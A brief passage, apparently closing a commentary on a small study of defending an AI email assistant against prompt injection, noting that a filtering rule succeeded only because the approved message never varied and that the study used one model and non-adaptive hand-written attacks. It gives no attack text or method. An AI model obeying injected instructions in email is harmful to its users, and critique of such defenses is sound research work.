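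That rule worked because the approved message was always the same, which is rarely true of email. The study is also very small, with one model and hand-written attacks that didn't adapt.
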